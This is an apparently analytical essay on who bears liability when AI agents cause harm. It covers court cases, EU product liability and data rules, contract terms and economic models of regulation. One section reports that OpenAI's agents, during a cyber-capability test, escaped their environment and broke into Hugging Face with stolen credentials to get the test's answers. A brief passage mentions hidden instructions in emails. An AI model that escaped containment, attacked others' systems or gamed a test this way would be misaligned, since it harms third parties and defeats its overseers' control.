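The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the website against another. Providers' terms, however, require the deployer to check a model's outputs. A deployer can therefore be responsible to its customers for the accuracy of those outputs even if no supplier has promised the deployer that they will be accurate.

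The Moffatt decision does not bind other courts, and nobody in the case sued a supplier of the chatbot. Moffatt was also Air Canada's own customer, and the chatbot only gave information. A refund agent acts on its own, which should make it even harder for the deployer to deny responsibility for the result.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the supplier's liability. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, was unsuccessful each time, and alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let much of the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' "agent", in the legal sense of a firm acting on another's behalf. According to Mobley, employers had handed Workday the traditional hiring task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others.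 In May 2025 the judge provisionally let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

Workday's contracts might require its customers to reimburse it, but they cannot stop applicants from suing it directly. The ruling is a limited precedent for AI agents. The judge assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The anti-discrimination statutes expressly cover an employer's agents, and no similar statute covers mistaken refunds. A company that supplies only the underlying model would argue that it is further removed from the hiring decision than Workday, which sold a finished screening tool.

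Perplexity's shopping agent logged into people's Amazon accounts at their request to browse and buy. PYMNTS reports that in March 2026 a federal court granted a preliminary injunction against the agent because Amazon had not authorised its access, even though the users had. The injunction is not a final judgment, and by June the case was before a federal appeals court. The agent was doing what its users wanted, so this was not a safety failure. But the court's reasoning matters to any deployer whose agent works on other companies' systems, because its customers' consent may not be enough to authorise access.

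None of these three decisions made a model provider pay for an agent's mistake.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face had no part in the test that led OpenAI's agents to attack it in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) reports that it was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, without the filters that normally block such work. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in a server for software packages to reach the internet. They then targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of the test's answers, and used stolen credentials and further flaws to get the answers from its live database. They also used accounts on four other services.

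Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company responded to the attack by closing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines, replacing credentials and bringing in outside forensic specialists. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked the attack code it submitted, so it had to run an open-weight model on its own servers to review more than 17,000 recorded events.

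No contract between a provider and a deployer could have divided this loss, because OpenAI was both. Hugging Face could not have bargained for protection either, because it did not know about the test. Even if Hugging Face had been an OpenAI customer, terms for buying access to a model would be unlikely to cover a break-in during OpenAI's own research.

Hugging Face's legal claim is plausible but uncertain. California's computer crime law lets the owner of a system recover the cost of checking it for damage, but only from someone who broke in knowingly. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* notes that the main federal hacking law also requires intent, and that nobody at OpenAI intended the attack. It suggests negligence may fit better, because OpenAI chose to disable safety filters in an environment that failed to contain the models. But courts often refuse to award negligence damages for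 purely financial losses. California's Supreme Court applied that rule in 2019 to businesses that lost trade because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Hugging Face would have to argue that the agents damaged its systems, rather than only costing it money.

Hugging Face has tried to bargain with OpenAI rather than sue. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants $100 million in computing and complete records of what the models did. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, the demand rests on Delangue's description of the incident as the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent, which others dispute. A victim making such a demand has more leverage if it could also sue.

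On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI under California's unfair competition law. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports LASST's claim that it had to divert its own work and resources to respond to the incident. LASST wants a court order against further break-ins, but such an order would not compensate Hugging Face. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

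LASST relies on a California law in force since January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the law as barring anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Neither the travel company nor its provider could use that defence in California. But the travellers would still have to prove their case, and each company could argue that it did not cause the leak or could not have foreseen it.

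California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI had deficient safety procedures, tested a dangerous product without oversight and misled the public, and he calls the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that California is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. The state can bring such a case even if the victim doesn't want to sue.

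### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will let consumers bring claims without proving carelessness. It covers products, including software, that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the directive's preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

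A company counts as a manufacturer if it develops a product, sells one under its own name or develops one for its own use. A travel company that builds its own refund agent is therefore a manufacturer, while one that only uses an integrator's agent usually is not. The maker of a defective component is also liable. A hosted model probably counts as a component, since the definition includes digital services without which a product cannot work. The model's provider is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the agent's design or the agent maker's instructions. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

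The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that sells an agent built on such a model is still liable for the whole agent.

Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property unless the owner uses it only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work.

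| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The travel company's $4 million in mistaken refunds | No. The victim is a company, and it lost only money |
| The travellers' leaked records | Usually not, because a leak does not destroy or corrupt data. It could cover psychological harm that a doctor recognises |
| A traveller's private photos, which an agent deletes | Yes |
| PocketOS's lost business database | No. The victim is a company, and the data were for work |
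| A hotel room that a traveller has to buy after an agent cancels the first one | No, because the traveller lost only money |
| An injury caused by an agent's unsafe instructions | Yes |

The directive would therefore cover almost none of the $6 million in the refund case. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) also stresses this gap, reporting that on 13 October the bank JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear any losses if they gave an agent their login details. Data protection law is more useful to the travellers, because the GDPR entitles people to compensation when a company's breach of it harms them, and the directive leaves that right in place.

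For harm it covers, the directive corrects several weaknesses of the contracts. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if the defect came from an update the manufacturer controlled or from the lack of an update needed for safety. An attacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, so the manufacturer of a defective agent would still be liable if the attacker used a hidden instruction in an email.

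The victim still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the court can help. Once the victim shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. It must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
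- an obvious malfunction caused the harm in normal use.

If the case is still too technically complex for the victim to prove, the court must presume that there was a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, provided the victim shows that this is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers will probably use this defence often.

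No contract can limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person. Suppose an agent deletes the private photos of 1,000 travellers, who each suffer €500 in losses. If the model was defective, they can claim the whole €500,000 from its provider, whatever the provider's terms. The provider can then seek repayment from the travel company if that company is also liable, subject to national law and their contract. Under the directive, a manufacturer can agree by contract to give up its right to recover from a small company that supplied defective software.

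Member states had to adopt national versions by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Germany's version takes effect that day. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that it covers apps, software and AI systems and lets consumers claim for lost data. An individual generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until it is part of national law, so victims in a country that is late have to rely on the older rules.

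### The argument for contract

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that contracts should divide most of the risk from commercial agents. The argument has five premises:

1. Courts are likely to extend tort liability to AI, because judges built modern product liability law largely without legislators, and broad liability could stifle innovation.
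2. The companies in a deal are the best judges of how to divide foreseeable risks between themselves.
3. AI systems could estimate the risk of each use and negotiate terms to match, so a florist would get more generous cover than a hospital.
4. The contracts could also provide compensation for outsiders.
5. A guaranteed payment is better than a lawsuit, which pays a few lucky claimants well and leaves the rest with little.

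Ball concludes that AI companies that join such a system should receive a shield against tort claims. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, and developers would have to publish basic information about how they train and test their models. Ball leaves out catastrophic risks, such as an accidental pandemic, because liability alone gives companies a weak incentive to prevent them.

The second premise is convincing for the travel company's own $4 million, because the company chose to let an agent make payments, can buy insurance, and knows its refund business better than a court does. The third premise describes a market that does not exist yet, since Anthropic and OpenAI offer the florist and the hospital the same standard terms. Europe's revised Product Liability Directive does apply to AI systems, although Ball writes that the new liability rules do not. The European Commission abandoned a separate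 proposal, the AI Liability Directive.

### Outsiders who never bargained

A reader commenting under Ball's essay identifies the main gap, between compensating outsiders and shielding companies from their claims. Nobody has to sign a contract with an AI company whose product might hurt them. The terms an outsider would accept depend on what the law would give them without a contract, and if the law gives them nothing, the companies have no reason to offer much.

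Suppose the $2 million loss from the leak falls on 10,000 travellers, at $200 each. Under a tort shield, the provider and the travel company could agree to pay each victim $20. The travellers would receive $200,000 and bear the other $1.8 million under a contract they had never seen. Lawmakers could prevent this by setting a higher minimum, but then legislation rather than bargaining would protect the travellers.

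The two companies can also gain together by ignoring a risk. Suppose that giving the agent access to every booking record makes it faster and earns the companies an extra $100,000 a year. The wider access also raises the yearly chance of the $2 million leak by ten percentage points, which adds $200,000 a year to the travellers' expected losses. The companies will keep the agent's access restricted if they have to pay for leaks, but otherwise they will lift the restriction and share the gain.

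The two companies make this deal easily, unlike in the hold-up problem, where they fail to make a deal that would benefit both. A more complete contract would not help, because the travellers who bear the loss are not parties to it. Under Coase's bargaining solution, the travellers would pay the companies to keep the restriction, but they do not know about it, and organising 10,000 people would be too expensive.

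In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) find a similar effect in a model with a user, an agent's provider and a platform where the user has an account. If users alone decide whether to let agents into their accounts, the provider spends too little on safety, because some of the harm falls on the platform and on other people. If the platform can veto agents, it can guard against those risks, but users and the provider invest too little because the platform could shut them out afterwards. Zhang and Xu suggest guaranteed access for agents that meet a verifiable safety standard. Their simulations are illustrative, so they do not show how large the problem is in practice.

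### The limits of tort

Tort law protects outsiders only if they can find out who harmed them and prove it. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved. Even a victim who learns this has to connect a developer's choices to the model's behaviour and then to the loss. A final judgment can take years or even decades, and most cases settle first, so courts produce few rulings to guide other companies. Judges in different American states may also disagree about which harms an AI company should have foreseen.

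This uncertainty weakens the companies' incentive to take care. If the travellers had only a 40% chance of recovering their losses, the companies would expect to pay $80,000 a year for the extra leaks, less than the $100,000 they would gain by removing the restriction.

The largest harms are a problem for both tort and contract, because no company can pay more than it has. Suppose a company with $1 billion could spend $20 million to cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point. The precaution would prevent $100 million in expected harm but save the company at most $10 million, so the company has no financial reason to take it. Van der Merwe and colleagues would therefore choose regulation over tort if they could have only one. They would prefer to keep tort as a supplement, because courts can judge new kinds of harm before regulators write rules for them, and because the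 industry may find it easier to influence a single agency than many courts.

Slow and unpredictable lawsuits hurt victims as well as developers. Ball could cite them as a reason to prefer contracts, but the comment under the essay suggests making lawsuits cheaper instead of abolishing the claim. The companies can also offer quick payment without a shield. They could promise $100 within 30 days to any traveller whose records leak, and anyone who refused could still sue. A traveller with a 40% chance of winning $200 several years later would probably accept, and the companies would save most of their legal fees. The companies would have much less reason to make the offer if the traveller could not sue.

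## Laws that dictate the terms

A bank and the travel company could rent the same model from the same provider and sign very different contracts. EU law requires the bank's contract to include help after an incident and often a right to inspect the provider, while the travel company has to bargain for both. Such rules fall between free bargaining and direct regulation, since they leave the contract in place but prescribe some of its terms.

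Such rules can make up for weak bargaining power. A provider can easily refuse one customer that asks for an audit right, but if European banks may not lawfully sign without that right, refusing means losing them all as customers. The rules help much less with proof, because a clause required by law can be as vague as one the parties wrote themselves.

### Data processors and suppliers to banks

Article 28 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) governs contracts with companies that process personal data for someone else. The travel company decides how to use its travellers' data, so it is the "controller", and a provider that handles the data on its behalf is a "processor". Their contract must require the processor to follow the controller's documented instructions, help the controller report breaches, supply the information needed to show compliance, and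 allow audits. The travel company can therefore order the provider to stop processing travellers' records, but Article 28 sets no deadline for the provider to comply.

The GDPR also extends these duties along the supply chain. A processor needs the controller's authorisation to bring in another processor. It must impose the same data protection duties on the new processor and remains fully liable to the controller if the new processor fails to meet them. So an integrator that passes booking records to a model provider can't escape the travel company's claim by blaming the provider.

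One required clause can get in the way of an investigation, because it makes the processor delete or return the personal data when the service ends. The controller chooses which, so after a failure the travel company should ask for the data back.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires certain terms in contracts under which banks, insurers and other financial firms buy technology services. It has applied since 17 January 2025, according to Bird & Bird's *DORA*. Under Article 30, the supplier must promise to help with any incident related to its service, free or at a price set in advance. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also include precise performance targets, a duty for the supplier to report anything that might materially affect its ability to meet them, and "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit".

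Suppose a bank uses an agent to refund disputed card payments, and this counts as an important function. The bank could inspect its provider's test records, which the travel company cannot do under standard terms. But if the performance targets cover only uptime, a model that approves the wrong refunds still meets them, and the provider might not have to warn the bank. The bank therefore needs to include accuracy in the targets.

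DORA does little to help anyone stop an agent quickly, and it does not require the provider to cut off a failing agent within five minutes. Contracts must include a right to terminate in cases such as a significant breach, but for important functions they must also include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service, to protect the bank's customers from a sudden outage.

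DORA mostly binds suppliers through their contracts with financial firms. The EU's financial authorities also directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical. The authorities can demand documents, inspect suppliers and recommend changes, including to the terms on which suppliers sell their services. Their first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

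### Suppliers to makers of high-risk AI

The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. If an integrator sells a hiring agent built on OpenAI's model, the July 2026 text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* requires the two companies to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other assistance the integrator needs to comply with the Act. The July amendment added AI models to the rule's list of supplies. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

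Article 25(4) does not list what the agreement must contain, but Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes categories. A supplier would report serious incidents connected to its model, including those it learned of through other customers. The travel company lacks this warning. The supplier would also disclose whether it keeps logs and share the relevant ones when the integrator suspects a risk. It would announce updates without being asked, since an integrator cannot ask about a change it has not noticed. Article 25(4) does not mention stopping an agent, but the integrator could ask for the technical help it needs to build the stop function the Act requires.

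An authority can easily enforce the duty to have a written agreement by asking to see it, but judging whether the terms are sufficient is much harder. The AI Office may publish model contract terms, though companies will not have to use them.

Long supply chains create another problem, because an integrator that buys the model through a cloud company may have no contract with OpenAI. Schnurr would place the duty only on suppliers that deal directly with the maker of the high-risk system, and have each of them collect information from its own suppliers. This is practical, because when an agent calls a search engine while it works, the search company may never learn that it is part of the chain. But a warning can get lost at any step, and Article 25(4) largely doesn't address what companies further up the chain owe each other.

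Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless their conduct showed that they had accepted such a use. A provider that did not market its model for hiring could then avoid the duty with one sentence in its terms. Large suppliers would benefit from a narrow duty, and Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to.

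The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delays these rules along with the Act's other high-risk duties. National authorities will mostly enforce them, while the AI Office will supervise most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. The Act's original list of breaches that carry fines did not include Article 25, but MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties in AI Act changes* reports that negotiators provisionally agreed to make breaches of the cooperation duties punishable.

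### Banned terms and government purchasing

The EU's Data Act makes some terms unenforceable instead of requiring others. Article 13 applies when one business imposes a term about data on another that tried and failed to negotiate it. The term does not bind the weaker party if it excludes or limits the stronger party's liability for gross negligence. The law also presumes a term is unfair if it stops a customer from getting a copy of data the customer provided or generated.

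A travel company in the EU could use Article 13 to challenge Anthropic's liability cap if Anthropic's gross negligence exposed the company's booking records. The article would not help with the $4 million in mistaken refunds, because it covers liability only for data-related duties. It probably would not give the company access to the provider's safety-filter decisions either, since the provider generates those. A company that clicks "accept" without asking for changes has not tried to negotiate, so it should request changes in writing.

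The US government prescribes terms when it buys AI, and it has rights that private buyers do not. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-25-22, which directs federal agencies to negotiate AI contracts that let them monitor a system's performance and risks. It also covers advance notice of new AI features. In March 2026, the General Services Administration published a draft clause that would make contractors responsible for the AI companies that supply them. An agency can terminate a contract if the vendor breaks it, and a vendor that knowingly bills for work that breaks important terms may owe triple damages under the False Claims Act.

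| Rule | Whom it binds | Which duties it covers | Who enforces it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 28 | Controllers and processors of personal data | Stopping: obey instructions. Reporting: help with breaches. Logs: information and audits | Data protection authorities | May 2018 |
| DORA, Article 30 | Financial firms, and suppliers through their contracts | Stopping: termination only. Reporting: incident help and warnings about service. Logs: inspection for important functions | Financial supervisors | January 2025 |
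| AI Act, Article 25(4) | Makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers | None by name, but any help that compliance requires | Mostly national authorities | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Data Act, Article 13 | Businesses that impose data terms on others | Logs: copies of the customer's own data | Mainly courts | September 2025 for new contracts |
| US memorandum M-25-22 | Federal agencies, and vendors through their contracts | Reporting: notice of new AI features. Logs: monitoring | The agency that buys the system | About October 2025 |

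### Whether contracts and conduct changed

The GDPR changed what contracts contain. OpenAI's data processing addendum, for example, closely follows Article 28. Contracts may need further changes even after the required clauses are added, as Microsoft's did. In 2018, a study for the Dutch government found that Microsoft's Office software was collecting data about how officials used it, without adequate limits. The government negotiated stricter terms in 2019, and Microsoft then offered similar terms to its business customers worldwide, so small companies got better terms without bargaining for them.

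The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces a parallel law for EU institutions, and its *Checklist 2* lists duties for processors much like those in Article 28. In March 2024, the EDPS found that even the European Commission, one of the largest customers, had a contract with Microsoft that did not adequately specify what personal data Microsoft could collect and for what purposes. The EDPS closed the case in July 2025, after the Commission had changed the contract and taken other measures.

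Regulators can also punish the supplier. In 2022, France's data protection authority fined the software company Dedalus Biologie €1.5 million after the medical data of almost 500,000 people leaked, partly because its contracts with laboratories lacked the clauses that Article 28 requires. The fine also covered poor security, so it is a poor guide to how large a fine for missing clauses alone would be.

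The GDPR affected companies' choice of suppliers too. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites used about 15% fewer outside technology vendors soon after the law took effect, and that the vendor market became about 17% more concentrated. The study cannot separate the effect of Article 28 from that of the rest of the GDPR, and the drop in vendors faded within months. But the findings suggest that such duties can push buyers towards the largest suppliers.

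There is less evidence about DORA. Large cloud companies now offer terms written for it, but they had also made concessions to financial regulators before DORA. In 2013, for example, the Dutch central bank cleared the country's banks to use AWS after AWS accepted the central bank's right to examine its services. Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of banks' cloud contracts before and after DORA, or a count of the inspections banks have carried out.

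A trial run in 2024 tested whether financial firms could list their technology contracts, as DORA requires. Of the roughly 1,000 registers submitted, only 6.5% passed every data-quality check. About half of the others failed fewer than five of the 116 checks, so many of the errors were probably minor.

### Clauses that nobody checks

Critics object that required terms fill contracts with pages of copied text. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, says in its *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021) that a contract should explain how the processor will meet the law's requirements rather than merely restate them. National authorities reviewed about 100 public bodies' use of cloud services in 2022 and found that many of these bodies had trouble negotiating with providers and tracking the other companies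 that handled their data.

Even a well-written audit right may go unused. Suppose an audit of the provider costs $50,000 and has a 5% chance of finding a fault that would cost the travel company $200,000. The audit is worth only $10,000 to the company, so it does not pay for one. If 1,000 customers faced the same fault, the audit would be worth $10 million to them in total, but each would prefer another customer to pay.

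DORA partly solves this problem by letting firms share auditors and by letting a public overseer inspect a critical supplier on behalf of all its customers. The GDPR allows certification for a similar purpose, though a certificate may cover only general security.

A copied clause can still be valuable after a loss, because a bank that never inspected its provider can then use its inspection right to find out why its agent failed. But Article 30 of DORA does not set the compensation the provider must pay, so a contract could contain every required clause and still cap the bank's claim at a year's fees.

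### When safety rules work better than liability

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) compares making companies pay for harm with setting safety rules in advance, and identifies four factors that determine which works better.

**Knowledge of the risk.** Liability works better than regulation when companies know more about a risk than regulators do, because the companies can choose the cheapest precaution themselves. The travel company understands its refunds and the provider understands its model, while a detailed rule could be out of date after the next update. But a regulator that received incident reports from every company could spot a rare attack sooner than any single company could.

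A company has too little reason to prevent harm it could never pay for. This favours safety rules for small integrators and for catastrophes, where damages could exceed what the company has. A $600,000 liability cap gives even a rich provider the same incentives as a firm with only $600,000, but lawmakers could address that by restricting caps instead of writing safety rules.

Liability also fails when victims do not know who harmed them or when each loses too little to sue. Travellers who each lose $200 may do nothing, and Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in by OpenAI's agent. Compulsory notices and logs can help by giving victims the evidence to bring a claim.

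**Administrative cost.** Courts need to act only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to check careful companies too. Suppose 10,000 companies run refund agents and inspecting each one costs $20,000 a year, or $200 million in total. If one in 100 caused a lawsuit each year that cost $500,000 to resolve, the lawsuits would cost $50 million. But inspecting ten model providers at $2 million each would cost only $20 million, so this factor favours liability over regulation much more for deployers than for providers.

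Shavell concludes that society should generally use liability and regulation together, with the balance depending on these factors.

### How a weak rule can reduce safety

A rule for one company can change what another does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025; later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) models a regulator, a provider that makes a general-purpose model, and an integrator that adapts it. The regulator moves first and can set a minimum safety level for either company or both. The companies then agree how to share revenue, the provider builds the model, and the integrator decides how much safety to add. Either company can walk away, leaving both with nothing.

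Let *g* be the safety of the provider's model and *s* the safety of the finished product. In the simplest version, revenue equals *s*, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they share revenue equally, the provider earns *s*/2 − *g*² and the integrator earns *s*/2 − (*s* − *g*)². Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5.

Suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49 but sets no minimum for the provider. If the provider still adds 0.25, the product reaches 0.5 as before. If it adds nothing, the integrator must supply the full 0.49. The provider then loses only 0.005 in revenue and saves 0.0625 in costs, so it stops investing. The integrator complies because it still makes a tiny profit, and the product is less safe than it would have been without the rule.

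| Minimum safety level | Provider's model | Finished product | Provider's profit | Integrator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the product only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the model and 1 for the product | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, by up to a quarter. If the minimum is below 0.375, the provider earns more by investing as before. A minimum above 0.5 cannot reduce safety if the companies stay in the market, because the finished product has to meet it. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, for every revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak minimum reduces safety.

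Rules for both companies can leave both better off, as the last row shows. An informal promise between them would not achieve the same result, because once the provider had built a model with a safety level of 0.5, the integrator would earn more by adding 0.25 than the promised 0.5. A contract could solve this if an arbitrator could measure safety, but the economic model does not include such contracts.

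Laufer cautions in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. It also assumes that an integrator can replace any safety work the provider leaves out. In practice, the travel company can add a refund limit but cannot retrain a hosted AI model. If a legal minimum required a better AI model, the provider would have to supply one or lose the sale.

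Tsoy's model does not produce the backfiring effect. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and to their not directly modelling bargaining and competition among downstream firms. The models also differ in how the integrator responds to the provider. In the example above, an unregulated integrator adds 0.25 whatever it receives, so only a legal minimum makes it do the work the provider left undone. Tsoy's firms already do more when the provider does less, so a minimum below the level they would choose anyway changes nothing, while a higher one increases safety unless it drives companies out of the market.

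The timing of the payment agreement also matters. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on how to divide the revenue before the provider invests, so the provider keeps its share even if it cuts back. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests before it negotiates fees, and it earns less from a less safe AI model. Tsoy's result therefore fits faults that customers can find in tests before they agree on a price, and the risk of backfiring is greater for faults they cannot see.

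DORA's contract rules formally bind the bank, but they also affect the provider if the bank uses its inspection right to check the provider's safety tests. If nobody uses that right, the provider can cut back on safety work and leave it to the bank, as in Laufer and colleagues' example.
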